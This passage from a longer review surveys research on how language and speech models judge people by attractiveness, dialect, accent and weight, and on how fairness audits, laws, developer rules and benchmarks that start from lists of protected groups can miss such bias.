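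People gave the faces an average of 3.0, while the models' averages ran from 4.4 for GPT to 5.2 for Grok. No model gave the lowest score. But the models put the faces in much the same order as people did. For GPT, Claude and Gemini, the rank correlation with the average human rating was about 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. A typical individual rater's correlation with the average of everyone else was 0.59. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the researchers averaged several ratings from each model but had only one rating per face from each person.

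These models have therefore learned what people find attractive, which they would need to show a human-like halo effect. Overrating everyone could weaken that effect, depending on how the ratings change.

Suppose a model's score for how trustworthy someone seems is 2 plus half their attractiveness rating. Adding 1.5 points to everybody's attractiveness rating would raise every trust score by 0.75 and leave the gap between plain and good-looking people unchanged. The gap would shrink if the model's attractiveness ratings were closer together than people's. If people rate two faces 2 and 5, and the model rates them 4 and 5.5, the difference in trust scores is 0.75 points instead of the 1.5 that people's ratings would give.

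Grandas and colleagues found that the models' ratings were higher and closer together than people's. If the rating a model gives is also what influences its other answers, a commercial model would have a weaker halo effect than people do. But the researchers suggest that training models to be agreeable, or filtering out unkind answers, may raise low ratings. A model could then rate a plain face politely and still treat the person as less trustworthy, to the same degree as if it had given a lower rating.

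They didn't test for a halo effect themselves, but they cite Kramer's 2025 experiments, which found one in ChatGPT. Some of those experiments made ChatGPT choose between faces from opposite ends of the attractiveness scale, which can make a small preference look large. A better test would be to have one model rate the same faces separately for attractiveness and trustworthiness. If its trust scores followed human attractiveness ratings more closely than its own, its generous attractiveness ratings would be masking a halo effect.

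The models' ratings also exceeded people's by more for some groups than for others. People rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while the models rated them only about 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. All four models rated Black faces more favourably, relative to White ones, than people did. Ratings fell by about 0.04 points per year of age for both the models and people. Grandas and colleagues suggest that preference training may have reduced the differences by sex and race but not by age. If so, the training didn't reduce differences for every trait the law protects, let alone for traits it doesn't cover. But the photographs mostly showed young White adults, so the results for race and age rest on few faces.

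## Accent and dialect in text and speech models

Both older and recent language models link some dialects with ignorance and low-status jobs. The evidence is stronger than for weight because it covers decisions about people as well as word associations. Findings on speech models are mixed. Most of the dialects and accents researchers have tested signal race or national origin, which discrimination law covers, so only some of the results are about people the law does not cover.

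### African American English

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise test for language models. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation starts "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

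For each adjective x, they calculated

q(x) = average over all tweets of log [P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version)]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version of one tweet and 0.2% after the standard version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. If the two probabilities are equal for a second tweet, the logarithm is 0, so the word's score, which is the average over both tweets, is about 0.35. A positive score means the model links the word more with the dialect. Because the score uses a ratio, it doesn't depend on how common the word is.

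The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, that asked Americans which words best described various ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three models from around 2019, linked the dialect most strongly with five adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". People in the 1933 and 1951 studies also chose all three words among their top five for African Americans.

The researchers measured the strength of the stereotype by subtracting the average q of the other adjectives from the average q of the 1933 stereotype words. For the translated tweets, the difference was 0.097 in the three older models. Since e^0.097 is about 1.10, the dialect made the stereotype words about 10% more probable relative to the other adjectives, a small but very consistent shift.

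Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with occupations. The models linked the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard and singer, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. In mock trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Among defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. The models had to choose a verdict and couldn't answer that a tweet was insufficient evidence, so these figures show the direction of the bias better than its likely size in a real court.

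The same models produced much more favourable adjectives when the prompt named the group. On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), GPT-3.5's top five adjectives averaged 1.05 when the prompt mentioned Black people (overt bias) and −1.03 when it only contained the dialect (covert bias). *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against the same dialect in reward models.

African American English signals race, which is a protected class, so the study doesn't directly show what happens to groups the law doesn't protect.

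### Appalachian English and random typing errors

An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes a small test of a dialect that US law doesn't protect. The researchers gave the three older models 226 story passages in standard English and in three other varieties. The stereotype strength was 0.029 for African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was not statistically significant. The Southern phrase "fixin to" evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as "finna", its African American counterpart.

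The researchers argued from these results that the models were prejudiced against African American English in particular. But the score for Appalachian English was also significantly above zero, which suggests some prejudice against that dialect too.

This evidence is weak, though. When the researchers inserted random errors into standard tweets, the garbled text also evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as African American English did. So relative to African American English, the Appalachian passages evoked them no more strongly than text full of errors, although the two comparisons used different texts. The adjectives were also stereotypes about African Americans, so the test could have missed prejudices that people hold only about Appalachians.

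### German regional dialects

German dialects provide a cleaner test because someone who writes in Bavarian usually belongs to the same ethnic group as someone who writes in standard German, and Germany's equal treatment law doesn't list dialect or region. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects. They translated 350 Wikipedia articles from dialect into standard German with GPT-4o and had a native speaker correct the translations. Two of the dialects are forms of Frisian, whose speakers are a recognised minority in Germany, but the results were similar for all seven.

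Each prompt described two writers, one who used standard German and one who used a dialect. In half of the tests the prompt named the dialect ("writes in Alemannic German dialect"), and in the other half it showed a passage in each variety without naming either. The researchers then gave the models two tasks:

- **Association task:** The model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. The score runs from −1 to 1 and uses the same formula as the test that asked models to pair words with "fat" and "thin".
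- **Decision task:** The model wrote short profiles of both writers and then made a recommendation. For example, it chose which of them should visit a job fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers. A choice that fitted the stereotype scored 1 and the opposite choice scored −1, so an average of 0.5 means that 75 choices in 100 fitted the stereotype.

In the association task, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 for linking dialect writers with being uneducated when the prompt named the dialect, and 1.0 when the prompt showed it. In the decision task, it scored 0.91 on education when it was given only the texts, meaning it matched the dialect writer with the less educated job more than 95% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest education score in that task when the prompt named the dialect, at 0.93.

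In the decision task, 117 of the 120 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt showed a significant bias in the direction of human stereotypes. Germans also see dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' choices in the decision task mostly matched this view. In the association task, however, the models more often linked dialect writers with being unfriendly.

One scenario involved choosing who should buy a home near skyscrapers and who should buy one near open fields. Dialects are more common in the countryside, so matching the dialect writer with the fields may be a reasonable guess. Steering someone towards farm work because they wrote an encyclopaedia article in Bavarian is harder to justify.

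Bui and colleagues tested the models on standard German with random errors in about half the words. Every model showed more bias against the dialects than against the garbled text on all traits except friendliness, so the models weren't simply reacting to text that looked wrong. In the decision task with dialect texts, there were 22 significant differences between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and the larger model was more biased in all 22.

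This is the best evidence on any of the three traits that AI systems learn stigma that discrimination law does not cover. It includes a fairly recent commercial model, the decisions involve jobs, and German dialect speakers have no clear legal protection. But German dialects are mainly spoken. Most applicants would write their application in standard German, and a model might treat the same person differently if they did.

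### Naming a dialect and writing in it

Bias was usually stronger when the prompt named the German dialect. When the two kinds of prompt gave significantly different bias scores, naming the dialect produced the higher score 70% of the time in the association task and 88% of the time in the decision task. Bui and colleagues present this as the opposite of earlier findings that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded more favorably when the prompt named Black people.

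The two findings may be compatible, because the earlier study named a race and the German study named a dialect. Developers have worked hard on how their models describe Black people and probably much less on how they describe people who write in Alemannic. If so, a label that nobody has trained a model to handle carefully would just make the stereotype easier to apply.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The study labelled tweets as African American Vernacular English without mentioning the writer's race. This label often increased the bias when models compared two tweets. So even for a dialect linked to a protected class, models' responses seem less guarded when a prompt names the dialect than when it names the group.

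Another, simpler explanation is that a model has to recognise a dialect before it can apply a stereotype about it, and a label removes any doubt about which dialect it is. Comparing a label such as "Bavarian" with an equally clear label for a protected group in the same task would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Comparing two writers side by side

Kondapally and colleagues mainly tested whether bias grows when a model rates two writers together. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as the 2024 study and asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated the two versions of a tweet either separately or in the same prompt.

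The researchers calculated an effect size for each trait by dividing the average difference between the two ratings by the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard version scored 0.3 points higher on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect size would be 0.6. These effect sizes aren't comparable with those from human hiring experiments, which usually divide by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves.

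When the models rated tweets separately, the bias was mostly small to moderate. It was largest in ratings of how articulate the tweet seemed, with effect sizes of about 0.59 to 0.69, and negligible in ratings of determination. When the models rated the versions together, the average effect size for DeepSeek-V3 rose by 52%, and the other two models also became more biased on most traits. However, some additional versions of Meta's Llama model didn't consistently show this increase when the prompt had no dialect labels.

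The researchers also retrained one Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. The bias then fell for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but when it compared them side by side, the bias fell for four traits and rose for eight. A developer who checked only separate ratings could therefore overestimate how well the retraining had worked.

Human recruiters and GPT-4 both showed more weight bias when they compared two people than when they judged one. Every prompt in the German study made the model choose between two writers, so a score of 0.91 probably overstates how harshly the same model would treat a single applicant, though perhaps not how it would rank several.

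### Dutch street language in people and models

*Straattaal* ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people in multicultural cities. It borrows words from Sranan, a language of Suriname, and from Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. For example, *doekoe* means money. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave similar tests to people and to seven models.

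The 83 people took an Implicit Association Test that paired Straattaal or standard Dutch words with names such as Mohamed or Thomas. Their average score was 0.99, which indicates a strong association between Straattaal and names that suggest a migration background. The models instead assigned each word to one of two names, and the researchers scored the answers from −1 to 1.

| Model | Association of Straattaal with a migration background |
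|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models have stronger associations. This fits the top of the table well, but size alone doesn't explain the order. The smaller Gemma model scored higher than the larger one, and the sizes of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 aren't public. The best models might score high because they are better at Straattaal, since a model must have learned a word to associate it with anyone.

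A high score here can reflect knowledge rather than stigma, because Straattaal developed among migrants and their children, and anyone who knows this could pair the words with the names accordingly. The researchers gave 40 people a version of the models' task, and these participants averaged 0.84, about the same as the best models. Many sorted every word by category, which suggests that they had worked out what the task was about. The researchers therefore doubt that the task measures anything implicit, and the same doubt applies to the association tests on weight and German dialects.

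Direct ratings are better evidence of stigma. On a 100-point scale from negative to positive, people rated Straattaal 44 points lower than standard Dutch. The gap was 10 points for GPT-5.1 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the latter was not significant. But the models' averages include prompts that told the model to answer as a Straattaal user, and those answers favoured Straattaal. The reported differences between types of prompt imply an average gap of about 25 points across all seven models when the prompt gave no such instruction. So the models seem to have learned the stigma against Straattaal less well than they learned who speaks it, or they express the stigma less readily.

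Straattaal signals ethnic origin, which discrimination law generally covers, and social class, which the American and British laws don't list. People placed it 36 points closer to "low social class" than they placed standard Dutch. Six of the seven models showed larger gaps, of 40 to 52 points, while Qwen3 went the other way.

### How chatbots answer people who write in a dialect

Chatbots can also give worse replies to users who write in some dialects. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent messages to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties, including Irish, Scottish, Indian and Nigerian English. Native speakers of each variety judged the replies. They rated replies to the other eight varieties 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping and 15% worse for condescension than replies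 to the two standard ones.

GPT-3.5 also tended to reply in standard English, whatever variety of English it received. Its replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of American English, but only 3% of the Scottish ones and 4% of the Irish ones. Replying in standard English isn't an insult, and some users may prefer it.

The ratings are harder to interpret than the German scores because the messages weren't translations of each other. The American and British ones came from Reddit, the Singaporean ones from text messages and most of the others from personal letters. A different group of people also rated the replies to each variety. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in topic or in how strict the raters were.

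### Mishearing a speaker and judging a speaker

Speech software can disadvantage speakers by failing to recognise their words, or by recognising the words but treating the speakers differently because of their accent. Only the second is like stigma, but an employer who sees a low score can't tell which one caused it.

Recognition errors can also lead people to judge a speaker unfairly. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that viewers rated a speaker lower when automatic subtitles contained errors. It cites earlier work in which video interview software made more errors with non-standard accents. Such errors could therefore make an applicant look less competent to a recruiter, even if the software has learned no stigma about the accent.

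Older voice assistants turned speech into text and passed only the text to a language model, so the accent never reached the model. Many newer models process the audio directly. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on spoken exam questions and found that accent made little difference to their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 80% and 82% of the English questions correctly in American, British and Indian accents. It did almost as well with the regional Jeolla accent of Korean as with the Seoul accent. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by up to 6.75 points, more than any change of accent did.

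This suggests that good speech models can interpret clear, synthetic speech in a range of accents. But exam questions have correct answers and don't require a model to judge the speaker.

### Less helpful answers to some accents

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, examined the quality of advice from three speech models. They used voice cloning to produce the same 40 questions in six English accents, each with a male and a female voice, and played them to the models. Another language model then compared pairs of answers, with no information about which accent each question was in.

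Answers to voices with an Eastern European accent won 31.6% of the comparisons on helpfulness, the lowest share of any accent. Many comparisons were ties, and excluding those, the answers won 142 and lost 192, a 43% win rate. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the researchers singled out the worst of six accents after seeing the results, and correcting for that raises p to about 0.04. Respectfulness hardly varied, with 88% of comparisons tied, so an audit that looked only for rude answers would have found almost no difference.

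Poor speech recognition can't explain the whole result. Two of the three models transcribed the Eastern European voices with an error rate of 5.8%, lower than for any other accent. The third sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing the recording, so its error rates are hard to interpret. The models also couldn't identify the accents, guessing "American" 95% of the time, so any effect of accent on their answers didn't depend on naming it correctly.

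When the judging model scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5, accent had no significant effect overall. Eighteen people then picked the most and least helpful answers from sets of four. They rated answers to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly lower than answers to the American accent, but they rated answers to the Indian accent highest, so the disadvantage did not apply to all foreign accents.

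The study's main weakness is that each accent had only one male and one female voice. Eastern European women did worst, with 42% of the answers they received scoring 1 or 2, but their voices all came from one woman's recording. The models may have reacted to something about her voice other than her accent, or to a flaw in the cloning. Only four of the 960 answers that Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three models, gave across all accents scored 1 or 2, so the problem may be smaller in better systems.

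### Hobbies, shopping and job interviews

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of too few voices by using recordings of 406 real people reading the same English paragraph. Their first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. The study tested twelve models on the recordings with five tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or assessing them as a job candidate.

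The researchers measured how much the answers varied between accent groups, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of answers for every group) to 100. With two groups, for example, a model would score 20 if it suggested cooking to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and hiking to everyone else.

| Task | Average of 12 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.3 | 0.8 | 22.5 |
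| Profiling a luxury shopper | 11.7 | 4.4 | 19.9 |
| Writing a story | 9.9 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| Casting an actor | 8.3 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 2.3 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

Lin and colleagues warn against taking reassurance from the low scores for candidate review, because most models rated nearly everyone as average in competence and assigned them average pay. The recordings contained no real interview answers, so the models had little basis for any other verdict. They might distinguish more between accents if the candidates gave substantive answers. In a second set of recordings, in which 24 speakers read many different sentences, the scores for candidate review were still low, but seven of the twelve models showed a significant difference between accents.

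A high score isn't always a sign of stigma either. Suggesting different hobbies to Korean and Spanish speakers may be stereotyping, but it doesn't necessarily rank one group above the other. Since every speaker had a foreign accent, the study can't show whether the models treat foreign accents worse than native ones.

*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared native accents, but only American and British ones. A synthetic voice read a short scenario, and the model answered a question that invited a stereotype about the people in it. Changing the accent moved Qwen2-Audio's bias scores by less than 3 points in every category. LLaMA-Omni's scores moved by up to 5.2 points, and its answers changed by a statistically significant amount on questions about gender identity and social class.

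The difference between the two models shows that a speech model is not inevitably sensitive to accent. However, the test measures whether a narrator's accent affects the model's inferences about other people, not its evaluation of the narrator. Neither accent carries much stigma, either.

### Which accents researchers have tested

Among groups without clear legal protection, researchers have studied speakers of German regional dialects by far the most thoroughly, but only in text. Tests of Appalachian and Southern US English have been small and used models from around 2019. In speech, researchers have tested models on regional accents of Mandarin and Korean, but only for whether they answer exam questions correctly.

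Foreign accents have received more attention, although US law already covers them through its protections for national origin. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) simulated hiring with language-model agents as employers and job seekers. A foreign accent lowered the odds of a positive decision by about 23%, while attractiveness raised them by about 42%. The accent effect was not significant at the final hiring stage, which had at most 60 decisions.

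No published study seems to have tested how a current speech model judges speakers with an Appalachian accent or a low-prestige British one, such as Birmingham, Liverpool or Cockney. Recordings of mock job interviews in several British accents exist. Researchers could give a speech model recordings like these, ask it to rate the candidates, and compare the results with its ratings of transcripts of the same answers.

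## Fairness methods that start from a list of groups

Researchers found most of the biases described so far by varying one trait, such as weight or dialect, and checking how the model's output changed. Developers and auditors usually start from a list of groups instead. They label each person in the data by group and compare the model's results across groups. This works well for groups on the list, but it can't detect unfair treatment of a group that nobody labelled.

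### Why the label matters

The simplest fairness standard is demographic parity, which requires a tool to select the same share of every group. If Ŷ = 1 means that the tool selects someone and A is the person's group, then for any two groups a and b

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Selection rates are almost never exactly equal across groups, so auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a tool passes 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67, which is below that threshold.

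A hypothetical hiring tool that penalises weight screens 500 men and 500 women, and a fifth of each group is fat. It passes 30% of the fat applicants and 50% of everyone else.

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 230 | 46% | 1.0 |
| Women | 500 | 230 | 46% | 1.0 |
| Fat applicants | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Other applicants | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.0 |

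An auditor whose data records sex but not weight can calculate only the top two rows, which look perfect. The bottom two rows come from the same 1,000 decisions, but calculating them requires weight data.

In reality, weight differs between the sexes, so a comparison by sex would show some of the penalty, but not much. The gap between the sexes equals the 20-point weight penalty multiplied by the difference between the shares of women and men who are fat. If a fifth of the men were fat, about two thirds of the women would have to be fat before the ratio for women fell below 0.8.

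Fairness training that uses the same labels has the same problem. One common method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, such as λ × |men's pass rate − women's pass rate|, where λ sets how much weight the gap gets. For the invented tool this penalty is zero from the start, so it does nothing to change how the tool treats fat applicants.

Equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, compares selection rates only among qualified people. That is often a better standard than demographic parity, because groups may differ in qualifications. But it still compares groups, so it doesn't help unless somebody records who belongs to which.

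Often nobody has collected data on weight. Large US employers already collect data on sex and race because they have to report them to the federal government. The EEOC advises employers not to ask about weight unless the job requires it, which is sensible advice for preventing discrimination but leaves auditors without weight data to analyze.

### Which groups the audit laws name

New York City has the best-known audit requirement. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The categories come from the form that employers file with the federal government.

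The required audits therefore don't cover weight, although city law has protected it since November 2023. They also don't cover age or disability, which the city has protected for much longer. The omission probably has more to do with which data employers already had than with any judgment about fat people.

The invented tool could score a ratio of 1.0 for each sex in this audit. An employer who used it in New York could still be breaking the city's ban on weight discrimination, and the audit would not show it. The audit law also sets no minimum ratio, so even a bad result for a listed group doesn't automatically stop an employer from using the tool.

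Compliance seems to be poor even for the groups the law names. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for a study published in 2024, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, since employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether it applies to them. Adding body weight to the list would do little for people who apply to employers that publish no audit.

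Colorado legislators took a broader approach in Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a long list of traits, including age, race, disability, religion, sex, reproductive health and veteran status, and on any other classification protected by state or federal law. Weight and looks would count only if Colorado or Congress protected them.

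Colorado's list includes limited proficiency in English, which is close to accent. But that doesn't cover people who speak fluent English with a strong accent, including native speakers from Appalachia. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a replacement and postponed it to 30 June 2026.

The European Union's AI Act takes its list of protected characteristics from other laws. It classifies hiring tools as high-risk, and Article 10 requires their developers to examine training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". EU employment directives prohibit discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

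The reference to fundamental rights might extend it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, which include language and social origin, so someone could argue that it covers accent.

The argument is harder to make for weight. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who said his local authority had dismissed him for being obese. The court held that EU law does not generally ban discrimination at work based on obesity, but that obesity can count as a disability when it limits a person's working life over the long term. A developer who followed that ruling would check how a tool treats people whose weight disables them, but could ignore how it treats other fat people.

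Developers have some time to decide, because an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. French employers must already comply with a national ban on discrimination by physical appearance, whether or not they use AI.

### The rules developers write for chatbots

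Hiring laws apply to particular uses of a model, but the rules of conduct that companies write for their own general-purpose models can affect a model's behaviour in every use. Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude directly in training, including to rank possible responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

The constitution's ban on "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics" applies only where the discrimination is illegal, so what it covers varies by place. Read literally, it covers a gym's chatbot that turns away heavy customers in New York City, but not the same chatbot in Newark.

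The rule is also limited to users. If an employer asks Claude to rank a pile of CVs, the rule doesn't cover the applicants, who are third parties and never talk to Claude. Another of the constitution's defaults, which Askell and Carlsmith word without reference to any group, tells Claude to maintain "basic dignity" in its interactions with users and to ignore instructions to demean them. That would stop a business from having Claude mock a fat customer or one with a Birmingham accent, but it doesn't protect a rejected applicant either.

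The more general part of the document protects the applicant. It tells Claude to weigh harms to third parties, and it lists both equal treatment and the "protection of vulnerable groups" as values to consider. Neither value depends on the law, but Claude has to balance them against around a dozen others, including people's autonomy. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that relying on judgment makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It is easier for an outsider to check whether Claude follows a rule about religion than whether it gave a fat applicant's interests enough weight.

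The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Root rules apply in every conversation, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can turn them off. User-level rules are defaults that users or those businesses can override.

The fairness rule, which covers "demographic details or protected traits", is a root rule, with exceptions only where the law or the context requires them. "Demographic details" is wider than "protected traits", but people don't normally call weight or a plain face a demographic detail. The rule against hateful content is also a root rule. It lists "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc.", so whether it covers weight, looks or accent depends on how broadly a reader interprets "etc."

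Insults aimed at anybody else fall under a separate rule against gratuitous abuse, which is only a user-level default. The *Model Spec* illustrates this with a short, balding professor who asks the model to make fun of him. The correct response is to do so, and the example is labeled as involving jokes about "non-protected characteristics". The example shows that the strength of the protection depends on whether a trait is on the list, though it doesn't permit cruelty to strangers, since the professor asked for jokes about himself.

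Two more of OpenAI's examples concern an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn. The model should write the advertisement but leave out the user's condition if it is "no white people" and include it if it is "no parents". US housing law protects families with children in many situations, so OpenAI's distinction doesn't exactly match the law. A request for "no fat people" would fall somewhere between the two examples, and a rater could reasonably decide it either way.

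The October text is no longer the latest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in December 2025 about teenage users, and another on 18 August 2026 about teenage users, false premises and how the model describes its own limits. Neither description mentions discrimination, so the wording about protected groups has probably stayed the same, though both refer to further minor edits.

Publishing these rules at least lets outsiders find the gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how a model is meant to treat them so that they can raise concerns about fairness. Someone who objects to the treatment of fat people can now point to the sentence that leaves them out.

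### Benchmarks that include physical appearance

Lists of groups also shape the standard tests, or benchmarks, that developers run on a model before release. Two of the best-known bias benchmarks have a category for physical appearance, so fairness research gives the trait some attention.

In 2020, Nikita Nangia and colleagues released CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other replaces that group with a different one. A pair on weight might be "He was too fat to be any good at his job" and the same sentence with "thin". The researchers calculated the probability a model assigned to the shared words in each version. The score is the percentage of pairs in which this probability was higher for the stereotype, so an unbiased model should score about 50.

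| Category | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 63 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Race | 516 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| Gender | 262 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Disability | 60 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 81.7 |
| All nine categories | 1,508 | 60.5 | 64.1 | 67.0 |

The three language models, from 2018 and 2019, all scored worse on appearance than on race or gender, as the gap answer predicts. But with only 63 pairs, the margin of error on an appearance score is about 12 points either way, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Two of the three models also scored at least as badly on disability, which the law protects, as on appearance.

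CrowS-Pairs also has quality problems. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined it and three similar benchmarks, and found many pairs in which the sentences differed in more than the group or the stereotype was unclear. A category with only 63 pairs would have too few left if many were discarded.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the Bias Benchmark for QA, usually called BBQ, in 2022. Each question involves two people from different groups. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. In the other version, the text makes the answer clear, and the test is whether a stereotype leads the model to the wrong person. For these clear questions the bias score is

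s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / all answers that name a person) − 1

For ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply s by the share of questions the model got wrong. Suppose a model names someone in 20 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 15 of those answers fit the stereotype. Then s is 0.5, the share of wrong answers is 0.2, and the score is 0.1. A model that usually answers that it can't tell gets a score near zero, even if its few guesses all fit the stereotype.

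Nagireddy and colleagues attribute BBQ's nine categories to the EEOC, and the CrowS-Pairs researchers also started from the EEOC's list. But both benchmarks include physical appearance and socioeconomic status, which are not on that list, so their creators must have gone beyond the law here, whatever list they started from. Neither benchmark has a category for accent or dialect.

A bad result on appearance is easy to miss unless developers report scores by category. Parrish and colleagues did this, but developers often don't. For example, OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, gives one accuracy figure for ambiguous questions and one for clear questions.

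Only 1,576 of BBQ's 58,492 questions are about physical appearance. A model could get all of them wrong and still score 97.3% overall if it made no other mistakes. Even a separate score for these questions would be a poor measure of bias about weight, because they also cover height, clothing, visible differences such as scars, and pregnancy, which US law protects as part of sex.

In practice, a modern chatbot is unlikely to fail this badly. GPT-4 answered BBQ's ambiguous questions about appearance almost perfectly, but it associated "fat" with negative words in the word-sorting test by Bai and colleagues. A near-perfect BBQ score mostly shows that a model can identify questions that can't be answered from the information given.

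### Tests built from a catalogue of stigmas

Some researchers have started from the 93 conditions in the Pachankis catalogue, which psychologists compiled without regard to what the law protects. Katelyn Mei, Sonia Fereidooni and Aylin Caliskan published the first large test of this kind in 2023, using six older language models, including RoBERTa and DistilBERT, that fill in a missing word.

The study took its prompts from the Social Distance Scale, a questionnaire that measures how willing people are to have a member of some group as, for example, a neighbour or colleague. For comparison, it included 29 conditions that carry no stigma. People then judged whether the words the models supplied were negative. Negative words were about 20% more probable when the prompt mentioned a stigmatised condition.

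The study also covered programs that label text as positive or negative, which companies use to sort reviews and complaints. These programs were more likely to label sentences negative if they were about people with stigmatised conditions related to disease, disability, education or mental illness. A company could therefore missort a customer's friendly message because it mentions such a condition. The programs' bias correlated strongly with that of the language models behind them (r = 0.79).

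*SocialStigmaQA*, which appeared later in 2023, puts the same 93 conditions into everyday questions. The two models tested, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, gave the biased answer to 45% to 59% of the questions, depending on the model and on whether the prompt asked it to reason first.

Those totals obscure a strong tendency to answer "no". When Flan-T5 answered without reasoning, it gave the biased answer to 69% of the questions where "no" was biased, such as whether to renew a tenant's lease, but to only 5% of those where "yes" was biased, such as whether a doctor should refuse a patient. A test made up entirely of the first kind of question would therefore have made the model look far more biased than a test made up of the second.

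The prompts that mention no stigma help to separate this habit from prejudice. On the lease kind of question, Flan-T5 answered "no" to 22% of these prompts and to 84% of those that mentioned a stigma, although the 22% comes from only about 23 questions. On the doctor kind, it answered "yes" 0% of the time without a stigma and 7% of the time with one.

Even this comparison may exaggerate the prejudice. Someone who writes "I interviewed a candidate. They are fat. Should I hire them?" implies that the candidate's weight is a reason for doubt, and a model might respond to that implication. Mei's comparison of each stigma with a harmless condition handles this better, because "They are left-handed. Should I hire them?" is just as strange a question.

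Nagireddy and colleagues also read 600 of the models' explanations and found prejudice that the scores did not reflect. One prompt asked whether to give a fat pizza driver a poor tip. The model's final answer was "no", which counted as unbiased, but its explanation described the driver's weight as a problem the driver should correct before going back to work. But the explanations were often incoherent, and rerunning the prompts with a different random seed could change the overall bias figure by more than ten percentage points.

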